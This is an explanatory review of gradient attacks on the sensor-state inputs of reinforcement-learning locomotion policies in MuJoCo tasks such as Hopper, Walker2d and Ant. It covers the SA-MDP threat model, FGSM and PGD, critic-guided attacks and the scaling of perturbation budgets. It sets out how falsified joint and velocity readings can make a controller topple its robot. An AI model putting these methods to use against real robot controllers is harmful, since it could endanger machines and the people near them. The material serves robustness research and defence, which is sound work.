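# Gradient attacks on the state-vector inputs of MuJoCo locomotion policies

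## Locomotion policies, their state inputs and the attacker's access

A gradient attack on a locomotion policy adds small errors to the numbers a simulated robot's controller receives, to make the robot stumble, stop or turn back. The controller, called the policy, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, the sum of rewards over one episode. An attacker who has a copy of the trained network can differentiate its output with respect to its input to find which small input errors change the robot's behaviour most. The idea came from image classification, where researchers had already found that tiny changes to a picture can change a classifier's answer.

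Much of the work on walking robots uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, and a family of tasks that OpenAI packaged in its Gym library. The Farama Foundation now maintains the library under the name Gymnasium. The policy in these tasks receives a state vector instead of a camera image. The vector lists joint angles, positions and velocities, and sometimes contact forces. Real robots have sensors for many of the same quantities. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical agents, includes inertial and joint sensing among the places where an adversary can corrupt a robot's perception.

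### Hopper and its eleven numbers

Hopper is a good first example because its state is short enough to list. The robot is a one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and it moves only in a vertical plane. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the policy outputs three torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The goal is to hop to the right.

The Farama Foundation's reference page, *Hopper*, lists the eleven inputs of the state vector in order. The first five are positions: the height of the torso in metres, and the angles of the torso and the thigh, leg and foot joints in radians. The other six are velocities: the torso's horizontal and vertical velocity, its angular velocity, and the angular velocities of the three joints. Gymnasium clips the velocities to the range −10 to 10. By default it leaves out the horizontal position, so the policy has no input for how far the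 robot has travelled.

The reward at each step is

r = 1 + dx/dt − 0.001 ‖a‖²

where the 1 is a bonus for staying upright, dx/dt is forward speed in metres per second and a is the vector of torques. The last term is tiny, at most 0.003 per step. An episode runs for 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, unless the robot fails first. It fails if the torso drops to 0.7 m or lower (it starts at about 1.25 m), if the torso leans 0.2 radians or more from upright, which is about 11 degrees, or if any other entry of the state reaches 100 in size.

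These rules make returns easy to interpret. Gymnasium lists 3,800 as the reward threshold for Hopper. A robot that reaches it over a full episode has earned 1,000 for staying up and about 2,800 for speed, which means it averaged 2.8 m/s and covered about 22 metres. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would get about 1,000, and one that hopped at 2.8 m/s but fell at step 200 would get about 760. So if an attack brings Hopper's return well under 1,000, the robot has almost certainly fallen early, though it could instead have travelled backwards.

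Gymnasium computes the reward and the fall test from the true state, so falsifying the torso angle to 0.3 radians does not by itself end the episode. To end it, the false reading has to make the policy output torques that tip the robot over.

### Larger bodies

The state sizes that matter for attack results and most of the formal definitions come from two papers by overlapping teams, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

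| Task | Body | State size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, planar | 11 | 5 positions, 6 velocities |
| Walker2d | two legs, planar | 17 | 8 positions, 9 velocities |
| HalfCheetah | two-legged runner, planar | 17 | 8 positions, 9 velocities |
| Ant | four legs, 3D | 111 | 13 positions, 14 velocities, 84 contact-force entries |
| Humanoid | two legs and two arms, 3D | 376 | 22 positions, 23 velocities, 331 entries for inertia, body velocities, actuator forces and contact forces |

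Returns are not comparable across tasks. Humanoid's bonus for staying up is 5 per step, according to Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, so a Humanoid that keeps its torso between 1 and 2 metres high collects 5,000 from the bonus over a full episode, even if it never takes a step. Farama Foundation's *Ant* gives a bonus of 1 per step and ends the episode only when the torso leaves the band from 0.2 to 1.0 metres or the simulation breaks down numerically. An Ant that walks steadily in the wrong direction can therefore stay "healthy" for the whole episode while its return drops below zero, so an attacker can do more damage this way than by making it fall.

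In older versions of the tasks, the two large state vectors also contain constant entries. Six of Ant's 84 contact-force entries belong to the fixed world and are always zero, and Humanoid has 28 such entries. Version 5 dropped them, so current documentation gives state sizes of 105 and 348 instead of 111 and 376. Users also reported in GitHub's *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that with MuJoCo 2.0 all 84 of Ant's contact entries were zero, as were Humanoid's contact forces. The installation notes in GitHub's *SA DDPG* and GitHub's *ATLA robust RL*, which hold code for the 2020 and 2021 papers, specify MuJoCo 1.5, so the papers' Ant results were probably obtained with working contact forces.

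An input that never varied in training still has weights leading out of it. Unless the budget rules it out, an attacker can set that input to a non-zero value and push the network into a region that training never covered. Attack results on "Ant" from two papers may therefore concern different inputs if the experiments used different simulator versions.

### What PPO, TRPO and DDPG leave to differentiate

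Three algorithms produced most of the victims (the trained policies under attack): proximal policy optimization (PPO), trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). All three train a policy alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates future return. They differ in the kinds of policy and critic they train, and these differences determine an attacker's options.

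PPO and TRPO train a stochastic policy. Given a state s, the network outputs a mean action μ(s), and the robot's action is sampled from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance Σ. Zhang and colleagues take Σ to be diagonal and the same in every state, so an error in the observation changes only the mean. The critic is a state-value function V(s), which estimates the expected return from state s. An attacker can differentiate μ to find how the mean action changes with the input, and can also differentiate V.

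DDPG trains a deterministic policy, which maps each state to a single action π(s). Its critic is an action-value function Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. This suits an attacker very well. The attacker wants a false state ŝ whose resulting action is bad in the true state s, and Q(s, π(ŝ)) estimates exactly that. The chain rule gives its gradient:

∇Q(s, π(ŝ)) with respect to ŝ = (∂π/∂ŝ)ᵀ · ∇Q(s,a) with respect to a, at a = π(ŝ)

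The second factor is the direction in action space that changes the estimated return fastest, and the first maps that direction back to the sensor readings. The critic's first argument stays fixed at the true state s.

V(s) has no such slot. The obvious substitute with a PPO or TRPO victim is to search for the ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ), but Zhang and colleagues point out that V(ŝ) is the value of really being in state ŝ, while the robot is still in s. Suppose Hopper is upright and the attacker finds that a reading of "leaning forward" has a low value. Given that reading, the policy outputs the torques that correct a forward lean. Those torques might topple an upright robot or just make it hop a little more cautiously, and V does not distinguish the two cases. A weak result from a V-guided attack on PPO is therefore poor evidence that the PPO policy is robust.

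Critics of either kind are used only in training, so a robot can run its policy without one. An attacker who copies the weights off a deployed controller might therefore have no critic.

### The threat model

At each time step the simulator produces the true state s. The adversary replaces it with ŝ = ν(s), the policy picks an action from π(·|ŝ), and the simulator computes the next state from that action and the true state s. The adversary does not push the robot, change its mass or alter the reward. The policy's weights stay fixed throughout.

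Zhang and colleagues require ν(s) to lie in a permitted set B(s) around the true state, because the problem would be trivial if the attacker could feed the policy any state at all. In their experiments, B(s) is a box in which each entry of the state may move by at most ε, the perturbation budget, in units scaled to that entry's normal variation. They also assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Gradient attacks fit this assumption well enough, because the attacker computes each false state from the current true one.

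The model favors the attacker, who knows s exactly and can alter every entry at every step without delay. If each error is small enough, the attacker can also create combinations that no working set of sensors would produce, such as a height that keeps rising while the vertical speed reads as negative. But the box excludes large faults in a single sensor, which a real intruder might find easier to cause. The results are therefore best read as a test of how sensitive a network is near the states it normally visits, and only as a rough forecast of attacks on hardware.

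Zhang and colleagues named this setting the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states S, actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The SA-MDP adds the permitted sets B. Its observation errors are the worst ones the box allows, whereas those in a partially observable process follow fixed probabilities. The SA-MDP also differs from a robust Markov decision process, where the physics varies within limits, and from a two-player game in which an opponent acts on the robot directly.

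For a fixed policy π, write Ṽ(s) for the discounted return from s under the strongest adversary. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

The false state ŝ appears only in the policy, while the true state s determines the transition and the reward. The minimum replaces the maximum over actions in the equation for an optimal policy, and Ṽ(s′) on the right-hand side is the value of the next state if the attack continues at every later step. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to a single solution, because each application multiplies the error by at most γ.

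Their proof rests on a change of viewpoint. If the policy never changes, the adversary can treat policy and robot together as one environment, in which its own "action" is the choice of ŝ and its reward is the negative of the robot's. That is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a strongest adversary exists and needs no randomness. (Learned adversaries later exploited this directly, by training a network to play that role.)

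A three-state toy problem from the same paper shows that a policy with a high ordinary value can have a very low adversarial value. The correct action earns 1 per step, and the correct action in the first state is the wrong one in the other two. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 100 in every state. If the adversary can make any state look like any other, that value drops to 0 because the policy takes the wrong action every time. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, since its behaviour does not depend on the observation.

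### From the Bellman equation to gradient steps

For three states, a computer can solve the equation by trying every ŝ. But Hopper's state consists of 11 real numbers and Humanoid's of 376, so the attacker can't try every ŝ, and usually has no formula for p either. Gradient attacks therefore replace the quantity inside the minimum with a differentiable function J(ŝ), which the attacker tries to minimize. J might be the critic's estimate Q(s, π(ŝ)), or the negative of the distance between the actions at ŝ and s. Even a perfect critic for the unattacked policy only approximates the original objective, because it estimates the return if the attack stops after this step, whereas Ṽ is the value if the attack continues.

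The simplest method takes one step. Near s the function J is roughly linear, so an error δ changes it by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of J at s. Each entry of δ can be anything between −ε and ε. To make the sum as small as possible, the attacker pushes every entry to its limit in the direction opposite to its gradient:

ŝ = s − ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method. For example, if a state has two entries, the gradient is (0.5, −2) and ε = 0.075, the attacker lowers the first entry by 0.075 and raises the second by 0.075, and J falls by about 0.075 × (0.5 + 2), or 0.19. Each entry moves by the full ε regardless of the size of its gradient, but entries with larger gradients contribute more to the fall in J. In general, the predicted fall is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so a longer state vector can let the attacker lower J further at the same ε, provided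 the extra entries influence the policy.

The linear estimate goes wrong when the network bends within the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking K smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

sᵏ⁺¹ = Proj( sᵏ − η · sign(∇J(sᵏ)) ), starting from s⁰ = s

Proj returns the point to B(s). For a box, this means clipping each entry to within ε of its true value. Zhang and colleagues typically set the step size η to ε/K, so K steps can never leave the box and the clipping does nothing. With this step size, an entry reaches the edge of the box only if its gradient keeps the same sign at all K steps. With a larger η, an entry can reach the edge sooner and still move back in later steps.

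Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst-case perturbation. PGD can settle in a local minimum of J, and J may be a poor proxy for the return. The return measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case return, because a better attack might lower it further.

### How studies measure the damage

Experimenters usually run one finished policy for 50 episodes without an attack and 50 with one, then report the mean return and standard deviation for each set. Zhang and colleagues followed this protocol in both papers. They also ran a control that replaced the gradient attack with uniform random noise from the same box. If the noise did as much harm as the attack, the gradients would have contributed nothing. When several attacks target the same policy, the lowest mean return is used to measure its robustness, because each attack gives only an upper bound on the policy's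 worst-case return.

The standard deviation in such results describes the spread between episodes of one policy. For instance, the 2020 paper's ordinary PPO Hopper policy had a return of 3,168 ± 542 without an attack. Over 50 episodes, the standard error of the mean is about 77, so a difference of a thousand between two attacks on that policy is unlikely to be due to chance.

Variation between training runs is a separate and often larger problem. Two policies trained with identical settings but different random seeds can differ considerably in how well they withstand an attack. For the 2020 paper, the team trained at least 15 PPO agents per task and 11 DDPG agents, and for DDPG they reported the agent with the median return under its strongest attack. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setting, ranked them by their lowest return under four of the existing attacks, and tested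 the median agent against their new learned adversary. Choosing the median agent guards against a lucky or unlucky pick, but the figure reported for "PPO on Hopper" still describes a single network. Two papers can therefore report different losses for the same task, algorithm and budget without either having made a mistake.

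## The first gradient attacks on state vectors, 2017 to 2018

The earliest gradient attacks on reinforcement learning policies targeted Atari games, where the policy's input is an image with thousands of pixels. One explanation for their success was that thousands of tiny changes, one per pixel, can add up to a large change in the output. If input size were the whole explanation, a policy that receives eleven or seventeen numbers should be much harder to fool. In 2017 two groups, one at Stanford and one at the University of Illinois, applied the method to state vectors. Both mainly wanted policies that keep working when the robot's mass or the floor's friction differs from the simulator's, and they used attacks during training to get them. That aim shaped what they measured, and neither paper reports how much a false state vector lowers the return of a MuJoCo walker.

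### Errors that produce larger torques

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, worked with four MuJoCo tasks: Inverted Pendulum (a pole balanced on a moving base), Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker. They trained all their policies with TRPO. Each policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units and output the mean torques μ(s), and the spread of the Gaussian around that mean did not depend on the state. To perturb a state, they took the gradient of the squared size of the mean action and moved the state along it:

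δ = ε ∇‖μ(s)‖² = 2ε (∂μ/∂s)ᵀ μ(s)

The perturbation makes the policy output larger torques, which Mandlekar and colleagues expected to destabilise the robot. The ε in this formula multiplies the gradient and does not limit the size of the perturbation. The perturbation is large where the torques change quickly with the state, and zero where the mean torque is zero. The team preferred the full gradient to the fast gradient sign method because the entries of a state vector are different physical quantities, and one fixed step size does not suit them all. Zhang and colleagues later described the Stanford method as a weak attack based on the fast gradient sign method, which is not quite right because it never takes the sign of the gradient.

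The team also used control theory to link large torques to fragility. For a linear system under its optimal controller, the guaranteed distance to the nearest uncontrollable system shrinks as the controller uses more effort. They expected policies trained on adversarial changes to the robot's physics to need less effort, and measured mean squared torque over 100 episodes. Compared with the ordinary policy, torque fell from 15.2 to 8.7 on Walker, but it more than doubled on Hopper, from 2.2 to 4.6, and rose slightly on Half Cheetah. Large torques are therefore at best an unreliable sign of a fragile gait, and an attack that only increases them may do little harm.

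An attacker in this framework could perturb the robot's physical parameters, its true state, or the observation alone. Only a perturbation of the observation fits the SA-MDP, and the team left those results out of the paper for lack of space. The published curves cover changes to the robot's true state and physical parameters. On Inverted Pendulum, with ε = 0.01, the ordinary TRPO policy performed poorly when the true state was shifted along the gradient. Policies trained with such shifts did better. The shifts were rare at the start of training and gradually increased to one step in ten. When they were more frequent than that in testing, a policy trained on random shifts outperformed the one trained on adversarial shifts.

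Even these curves do not isolate the effect of the gradient. The random shifts were uniform between −δ and δ, so they were on average half as large as the adversarial ones. Mandlekar and colleagues also trained 15 policies of each type and kept the one with the best learning curve, because the method often produced poor policies. For changes in mass and friction, they could not tell whether adversarial training had any substantial advantage over random variation.

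### The action with the lowest value

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, called the Stanford loss a heuristic, because the perturbation that produces the largest torques is not guaranteed to be the most harmful. They instead used the critic, defining the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q value and an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the policy more likely to take that action. Image classification has no counterpart to this worst action, because any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, whereas many wrong torques do a robot almost no harm.

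The definition depends on the critic's accuracy. Pattanaik and colleagues assumed that training had brought Q close to its optimal values, but acknowledged that nobody had proved this for neural networks.

Their simplest attack on DDPG uses no gradient. The attacker draws random errors, adds each one to the true state s, and runs the policy on each candidate ŝ to get an action. The critic then gives the value of each action in the true state, Q(s, π(ŝ)), and the attacker uses the candidate with the lowest value.

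The gradient attack searches along a line. The attacker computes

∇Q(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂π/∂s)ᵀ ∂Q/∂a

scales it to unit length, and tries several points at random distances in the opposite direction. The scoring is the same as in the sampling attack, with the true state as the critic's first argument. Pattanaik and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, which takes as many steps as the other attacks draw samples and uses whatever state it ends on, without scoring it.

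They compared these attacks on cart-pole and mountain car, whose state vectors have only four and two entries. They attacked a double deep Q-network, which picks from a few discrete actions, and a Q-learner built from radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps spread over the state space. The gradient attack with scoring did the most damage, followed by plain sampling. Gradient descent and the attack that Huang and colleagues had used on Atari did less. Huang's attack lowers the probability of the best action, which can leave the policy taking the second-best one. The damage shows that a short state vector does not protect a deep network. The radial-basis learner held up better, which the team attributed to its smoother output.

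Random sampling beat gradient descent, which is a little surprising. Both of the stronger attacks scored their candidates at the true state before using one, and neither of the weaker attacks did, so the scoring may have mattered more than the gradient. The small size of the tasks probably helped too, because an attacker needs the gradient more when the state has more entries. Suppose all d entries of the state influence Q equally and each error is uniform between −ε and ε. To a linear approximation, the largest possible fall in Q is √(3d) times the standard deviation of the change that random errors produce. The best of a few hundred random draws usually lowers Q by a little under three standard deviations. The maximum is about 2.4 standard deviations for mountain car, so sampling finds nearly the whole effect. It is 5.7 for Hopper and about 34 for Humanoid, so sampling would find roughly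 half the effect on Hopper and less than a tenth on Humanoid.

The paper has no such comparison for Hopper or Half Cheetah. For those robots, the team used the gradient attack only to retrain DDPG policies, with errors of size 0.03 for Hopper and 0.05 for Half Cheetah, measured as the Euclidean length of the whole error on states scaled between 0 and 1. They then tested the policies while varying the simulated robots' physical parameters, with 100 episodes per setting and four random seeds. The retrained policies earned more reward than ordinary DDPG policies with the same amount of training across a wide range of settings. Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2018) repeated the definition and the gradient formula in a three-page conference abstract with the same title.

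### The gradient that a false reading calls for

The two-term formula is the correct derivative for a robot that actually moves from s to a nearby state. The term ∂Q/∂s is the change in value due to the new state, and (∂π/∂s)ᵀ ∂Q/∂a is the change due to the policy's different action. A false reading changes only the action, so only the second term belongs in the attack.

Zhang and colleagues called the extra term a "glitch" and removed it. Their version of the critic-guided attack runs PGD on Q(s, π(ŝ)), holding s at the true state for all K steps, and they found it more successful than the original. The attack is close to DDPG's training rule in reverse. DDPG adjusts the policy's weights to raise Q(s, π(s)), while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input ŝ to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)).

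A small example shows the steps. Take a policy with two normalised inputs and one torque, a = −2s₁ − s₂, and a critic Q = −(a + 0.5)², for which the best torque is −0.5. The true state is (0.2, −0.1) and the budget is ε = 0.075. Without an attack the policy outputs a = −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, and the value is −0.04. The two factors of the gradient are

∂Q/∂a = −2(a + 0.5) = −0.4 and ∂π/∂s = (−2, −1)

and their product is (0.8, 0.4). Both entries are positive, so the attacker lowers both inputs by 0.075, to (0.125, −0.175). The torque becomes −0.075 and the value drops to −(0.425)², or about −0.18. The linear estimate of the fall was 0.075 × 1.2 = 0.09. The actual fall is 0.14, because Q gets steeper as the torque moves away from −0.5. If the attacker had raised both inputs instead, the torque would have been −0.525 and the value almost 0, which is better than with no attack at all.

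Lowering both inputs is the best the attacker can do here, because the box only allows torques between −0.525 and −0.075. If the motor accepts torques from −1 to 1, the worst action by Pattanaik and colleagues' definition is a = 1, with a value of −2.25. This budget is far too small to produce that action, so in practice the attack searches for the worst action that a small error can produce.

On the same example, attacking with the Stanford loss helps the robot. The squared torque grows as the torque a moves from −0.3 towards −0.525, so an attacker who follows its gradient raises both inputs and makes the robot's torque nearly perfect.

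The two-term gradient can go wrong in the same way once the critic depends on the state. Add −2s₁ − s₂ to the critic, so that larger readings mean a worse situation. In the true state this contributes a constant −0.3 whatever the torque is. The corrected attack therefore lowers both inputs as before, and the value falls from −0.34 to −0.48. But the two-term gradient is now

(0.8 − 2, 0.4 − 1) = (−1.2, −0.6)

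and an attacker who follows it raises both inputs by 0.075. Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) drops from −0.34 to −0.53, which looks like a success. The robot is still in s, though, and there the new torque has a value of −0.30, higher than before the attack.

Pattanaik and colleagues' scoring step would have prevented this mistake. Every point on their search line within the budget has a higher value in the true state than the original observation does, so the attacker would reject them all and leave the observation unchanged. Scoring can keep an attack from backfiring, but it only compares points along the chosen direction and can't find a better one.

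On a walking robot, the extra term is probably large. A single torque on Hopper acts only briefly, and the policy can correct many mistakes at the next step, so Q changes fairly little with one action. But being a few degrees closer to falling can lead to a fall that ends the episode early.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), a study of attacks on controllers trained under safety limits, gives another reason to hold the first argument fixed. A critic may give poor estimates for states absent from its training, and false states can easily be such states. The study's attack converged in a few steps and within 10 milliseconds. A simulator can be paused while the attack is computed, but on a real robot with Hopper's 8-millisecond control step, an attack that took the full 10 milliseconds would deliver its false reading slightly late.

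*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the corrected form as one of its test attacks on a Half Cheetah policy trained with soft actor-critic, another algorithm that learns a Q function. The paper's code blocks the gradient at the critic's state input, so the derivative passes only through the action.

### Victims without an action-value critic

An attacker who lowers V(ŝ) on a PPO or TRPO victim repeats the two-term mistake. For a deterministic policy, the value of a state is the value of the action that the policy takes there:

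V(ŝ) = Q(ŝ, π(ŝ))

so the gradient of V is the two-term gradient. For the Gaussian policies of PPO and TRPO, V averages Q over the sampled actions, and its gradient mixes the two effects in the same way. With a Q function the attacker can simply drop ∂Q/∂s, but the gradient of V does not come in separate parts. In the extended example, V falls from −0.34 to −0.53 while the robot does better than before.

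Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separated the two effects in an experiment on PPO, though they used a highway-driving simulator with five discrete actions instead of a walking robot. They computed one perturbation that lowered V and another that made the policy less likely to choose its preferred action. They tested each on the observation alone and on the actual positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. Lowering V did more damage when the cars' positions and speeds really changed, while attacking the policy did more when only the observation changed. This matches the algebra, since V is the right quantity to lower only if the state really changes.

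Retraining on the V-guided false observations did not help the driving policy in heavier traffic either. Schott and colleagues argue that these observations look dangerous when the road is clear, so the policy learns to treat signs of danger as safe.

Zhang and colleagues had no Q function for PPO, so they used the V-guided attack as their baseline. It lowered the return of their ordinary Walker2d policy by less than 1 percent, whereas an attack using a critic trained for the purpose lowered it by about 80 percent. The V-guided attack therefore missed most of the policy's vulnerability. Mandlekar and colleagues' TRPO policies had no Q function either. Despite its weaknesses, their loss avoids this problem because it needs only the policy network.

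### Flat and inaccurate critics

The attack needs an accurate Q function, or critic, because the direction of the corrected update depends on ∂Q/∂a. If the critic ranks the torques wrongly, the attacker moves the readings in a useless direction, and by a full step even when the gradient is tiny, because the update uses only the gradient's sign. Zhang and colleagues list three kinds of critic that make the attack fail: those that are poorly trained, those whose output changes sharply with tiny changes in the action, and those with obfuscated gradients, where the local slope is a poor guide to the function as a whole.

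Successful training can cause a milder version of the same problem. DDPG moves its policy towards the torques with the highest Q, and at a maximum inside the torque limits ∂Q/∂a is zero. With the simple critic from earlier, if the true state is (0.25, 0), the policy outputs the ideal torque of −0.5, the gradient is zero, and PGD started from the true state never moves. Yet raising or lowering both inputs by 0.075 would reduce the value from 0 to about −0.05. Starting PGD from a random point avoids this. Real policies rarely reach the maximum exactly, but close to it the gradient is small, and a small error in the critic can reverse its sign.

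In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a real robot, a small wheeled vehicle that drove 300-step segments of an indoor track. Its policy was trained with a version of PPO that limits speeding and received 130 numbers: 128 from a compressed camera image, plus the measured forward speed and turning rate. Training had also produced a state-value critic for future safety violations, but its estimate changed little with the inputs. One attack moved each input by up to 0.1 in the direction that raised this estimate, and the robot left the track in only 3 of 10 segments.

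Fan and colleagues found that the critic was "nearly flat" within the budget and that its gradient mainly reduced the throttle, although the attack was meant to make the robot break a speed limit. Because it was a state-value critic, the attack also had the V problem. With the same budget, they then used the policy's own gradients to change its action as much as possible, and the robot left the track in 5 of 5 segments. Five segments is a small sample, but both attacks targeted the same policy, and random noise of the same size never drove it off the track. Tests with only the critic attack and random noise would have made the controller seem fairly robust.

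## Scaling the perturbation budget for each state dimension

The attacks on the wheeled robot could change each input by up to 0.1, but the physical size of that change depends on the input's scale. This is rarely a problem for attacks on images, because every pixel measures brightness on the same scale. Hopper's state vector, however, mixes metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second.

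Suppose an attacker could change every raw entry of that vector by up to 0.075. For the torso angle, 0.075 radians is 4.3 degrees, more than a third of the lean that ends an episode. For the foot's angular velocity, 0.075 radians per second is a tiny change, because the joint often turns at several radians per second. The limit would also depend on the choice of units. If the simulator reported angles in degrees, the same 0.075 would allow angle errors 57 times smaller.

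### Scaling by range and by standard deviation

Pattanaik and colleagues used a Euclidean budget of 0.03 for Hopper. With states scaled to between 0 and 1, this allows an error of 3 percent of the range in a single entry, or about 0.9 percent in each of the eleven entries if the attacker spreads it evenly.

A dimension's range is an unreliable scale for its budget because it depends on extreme values. One violent fall in the data can widen the range and so increase the permitted error at every ordinary step. The simulator's own limits are also a poor scale, because they can be the same for dimensions that vary by very different amounts. Gymnasium lets Hopper's velocities run from −10 to 10, so 3 percent of the range is 0.6 metres per second for the forward speed and 0.6 radians per second for the foot joint. In recordings of a skilled Hopper, the standard deviation is about 0.6 metres per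 second for the forward speed and 5.8 radians per second for the foot joint. The permitted error is therefore about one standard deviation for the forward speed but only a tenth of one for the foot joint.

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues changed both the scaling and the way of measuring the error. As the team explains in the notes to its SA DDPG code on GitHub, positions and velocities differ in magnitude, so the code multiplies ε by the standard deviation of each state value. If entry i has mean mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, its normalised value is

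zᵢ = (sᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ

and the attacker may change each zᵢ by at most ε. The mean cancels when the true value is subtracted from the false one, which leaves

|ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε σᵢ

This is a maximum-norm limit: only the largest scaled error counts, so the attacker can use the full allowance on every entry at once.

The choice between the two norms also changes how the attacker divides the budget among the state entries. In the earlier example, with a gradient of (0.5, −2) and a maximum-norm budget of 0.075, J fell by about 0.19. Under a Euclidean limit of the same size, the most damaging error lies along the gradient. It moves the first entry by only 0.018 and the second by 0.073, and J falls by about 0.15. The difference is small with two entries, but it grows with the number of entries in the state vector.

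### A Hopper budget in degrees and metres

Converting ε = 0.075 into physical errors requires the standard deviations of Hopper's eleven state entries. Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on expert trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper*, the page for a model that learned to control the robot from recorded episodes, lists all eleven. Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on medium trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* and *Decision Transformer model trained on medium-replay trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* give two more sets from weaker data, the first from a policy of middling skill and the second from experience gathered while such a policy was still learning. The average forward speeds in the three datasets are 2.6, 2.1 and 1.4 metres per second, respectively. Zhang and colleagues did not attack any of these policies, so the conversions are illustrative.

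| Entry of Hopper's state | Permitted error, expert data | Medium data | Medium-replay data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 1.2 cm | 1.3 cm | 1.3 cm |
| Torso angle | 0.19° | 0.23° | 0.27° |
| Thigh joint angle | 0.61° | 0.92° | 1.48° |
| Foot joint angle | 2.5° | 2.6° | 2.4° |
| Forward speed | 4.4 cm/s | 6.4 cm/s | 7.9 cm/s |
| Leg joint angular velocity | 10°/s | 6.9°/s | 7.1°/s |
| Foot joint angular velocity | 25°/s | 24°/s | 22°/s |

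Most of these errors are small. The torso starts at a height of 1.25 metres, and the attacker can misreport that height by about a centimetre. The reported torso angle is off by a fifth of a degree, while the robot has to lean about 11 degrees to fail.

At the same ε, the permitted error in the thigh angle is 2.4 times as large with the medium-replay data as with the expert data, but the permitted error in the leg's angular velocity is smaller.

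Walker2d shows even more clearly that σ measures the robot's gait rather than the quality of its sensors. The robot's body is symmetrical, but the policy behind Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on expert trajectories sampled from the Gym Walker2d* holds the left thigh almost still. The standard deviation of the thigh angle is 0.024 radians on the left and 0.173 on the right. With Walker2d's usual budget of 0.05, the attacker may misreport the left thigh angle by only 0.07 degrees, but the right by 0.5. The limits on two identical joint sensors differ by a factor of seven because this policy moves the two legs differently.

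### Where the standard deviations come from

For the PPO experiments, σ comes from the training code, which updates a running mean and standard deviation for each entry as the robot learns. These statistics include early episodes in which the robot mostly falls over, so σ can be larger than it would be for the finished gait alone. As a rough guide to the size of this effect, the thigh angle's standard deviation in the Hopper data is about 60 percent larger in the medium-replay set, which includes such early episodes, than in the medium set. The torso height's standard deviation is almost the same in both. The 2021 code builds on the 2020 PPO code, according to its GitHub page, so the budgets in the two papers are probably in the same units.

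Each PPO victim therefore has its own σ, so two victims attacked with ε = 0.075 may face different physical errors, and a comparison between an ordinary policy and a defended one can be unfair in either direction. This may have happened with HalfCheetah. Without an attack, Zhang and colleagues measured a return of 7,117 for ordinary PPO and 3,632 for SA-PPO, a version trained to keep its actions stable when the observation changes slightly. HalfCheetah's return comes almost entirely from forward speed, so the defended robot ran about half as fast. Its joints probably swung more slowly too, in which case the same ε = 0.15 would allow smaller errors in its velocity readings and make the defended policy look somewhat more robust than it is. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the defended policy kept most of its return under attack while the ordinary one ran backwards.

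The DDPG tests avoid the problem because the team measured σ on data from the undefended policy and multiplied ε by those values. A defended and an undefended policy on the same task are therefore tested with the same errors in metres and radians, although the box may fit the defended policy's own movements badly.

### Inputs that hardly vary

A standard deviation is a sensible unit for a joint that swings back and forth. For an input that is almost always zero, it isn't. Many of Ant's 84 contact-force entries are of this kind, and Gym caps their size at 1. Consider a simplified entry that equals 1 in a fraction p of all steps and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so when contact occurs its normalised value is

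(1 − p) / √(p(1−p)) = √((1−p)/p)

If contact occurs in one in ten thousand steps, the entry's normalised value during contact is about 100. The PPO code clips normalised states to between −10 and 10, so the network receives 10 instead. Clipping affects an on-off entry like this one if contact occurs in fewer than about 1 percent of steps.

Clipping slightly helps the attacker here, because it raises an error of 0.15 from 0.15 percent to 1.5 percent of the difference the network receives between contact and no contact. That is still too small to fake a full contact. Clipping hardly affects joint positions and velocities. For example, Gymnasium already limits Hopper's foot velocity to 10 radians per second, only about 1.7 standard deviations.

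Some inputs never change, such as the six contact entries in Ant that belong to the fixed world. Their standard deviation is zero, so the rule |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ εσᵢ allows no error in them. An attacker who multiplies ε by σ and perturbs the raw state, as in the DDPG tests, therefore leaves these inputs unchanged. But an attack on the normalised vector, as in the PPO code, can add ε to them directly, moving each network input from 0 to 0.15. Because normalisation code usually adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, this change corresponds to a physical error of almost zero.

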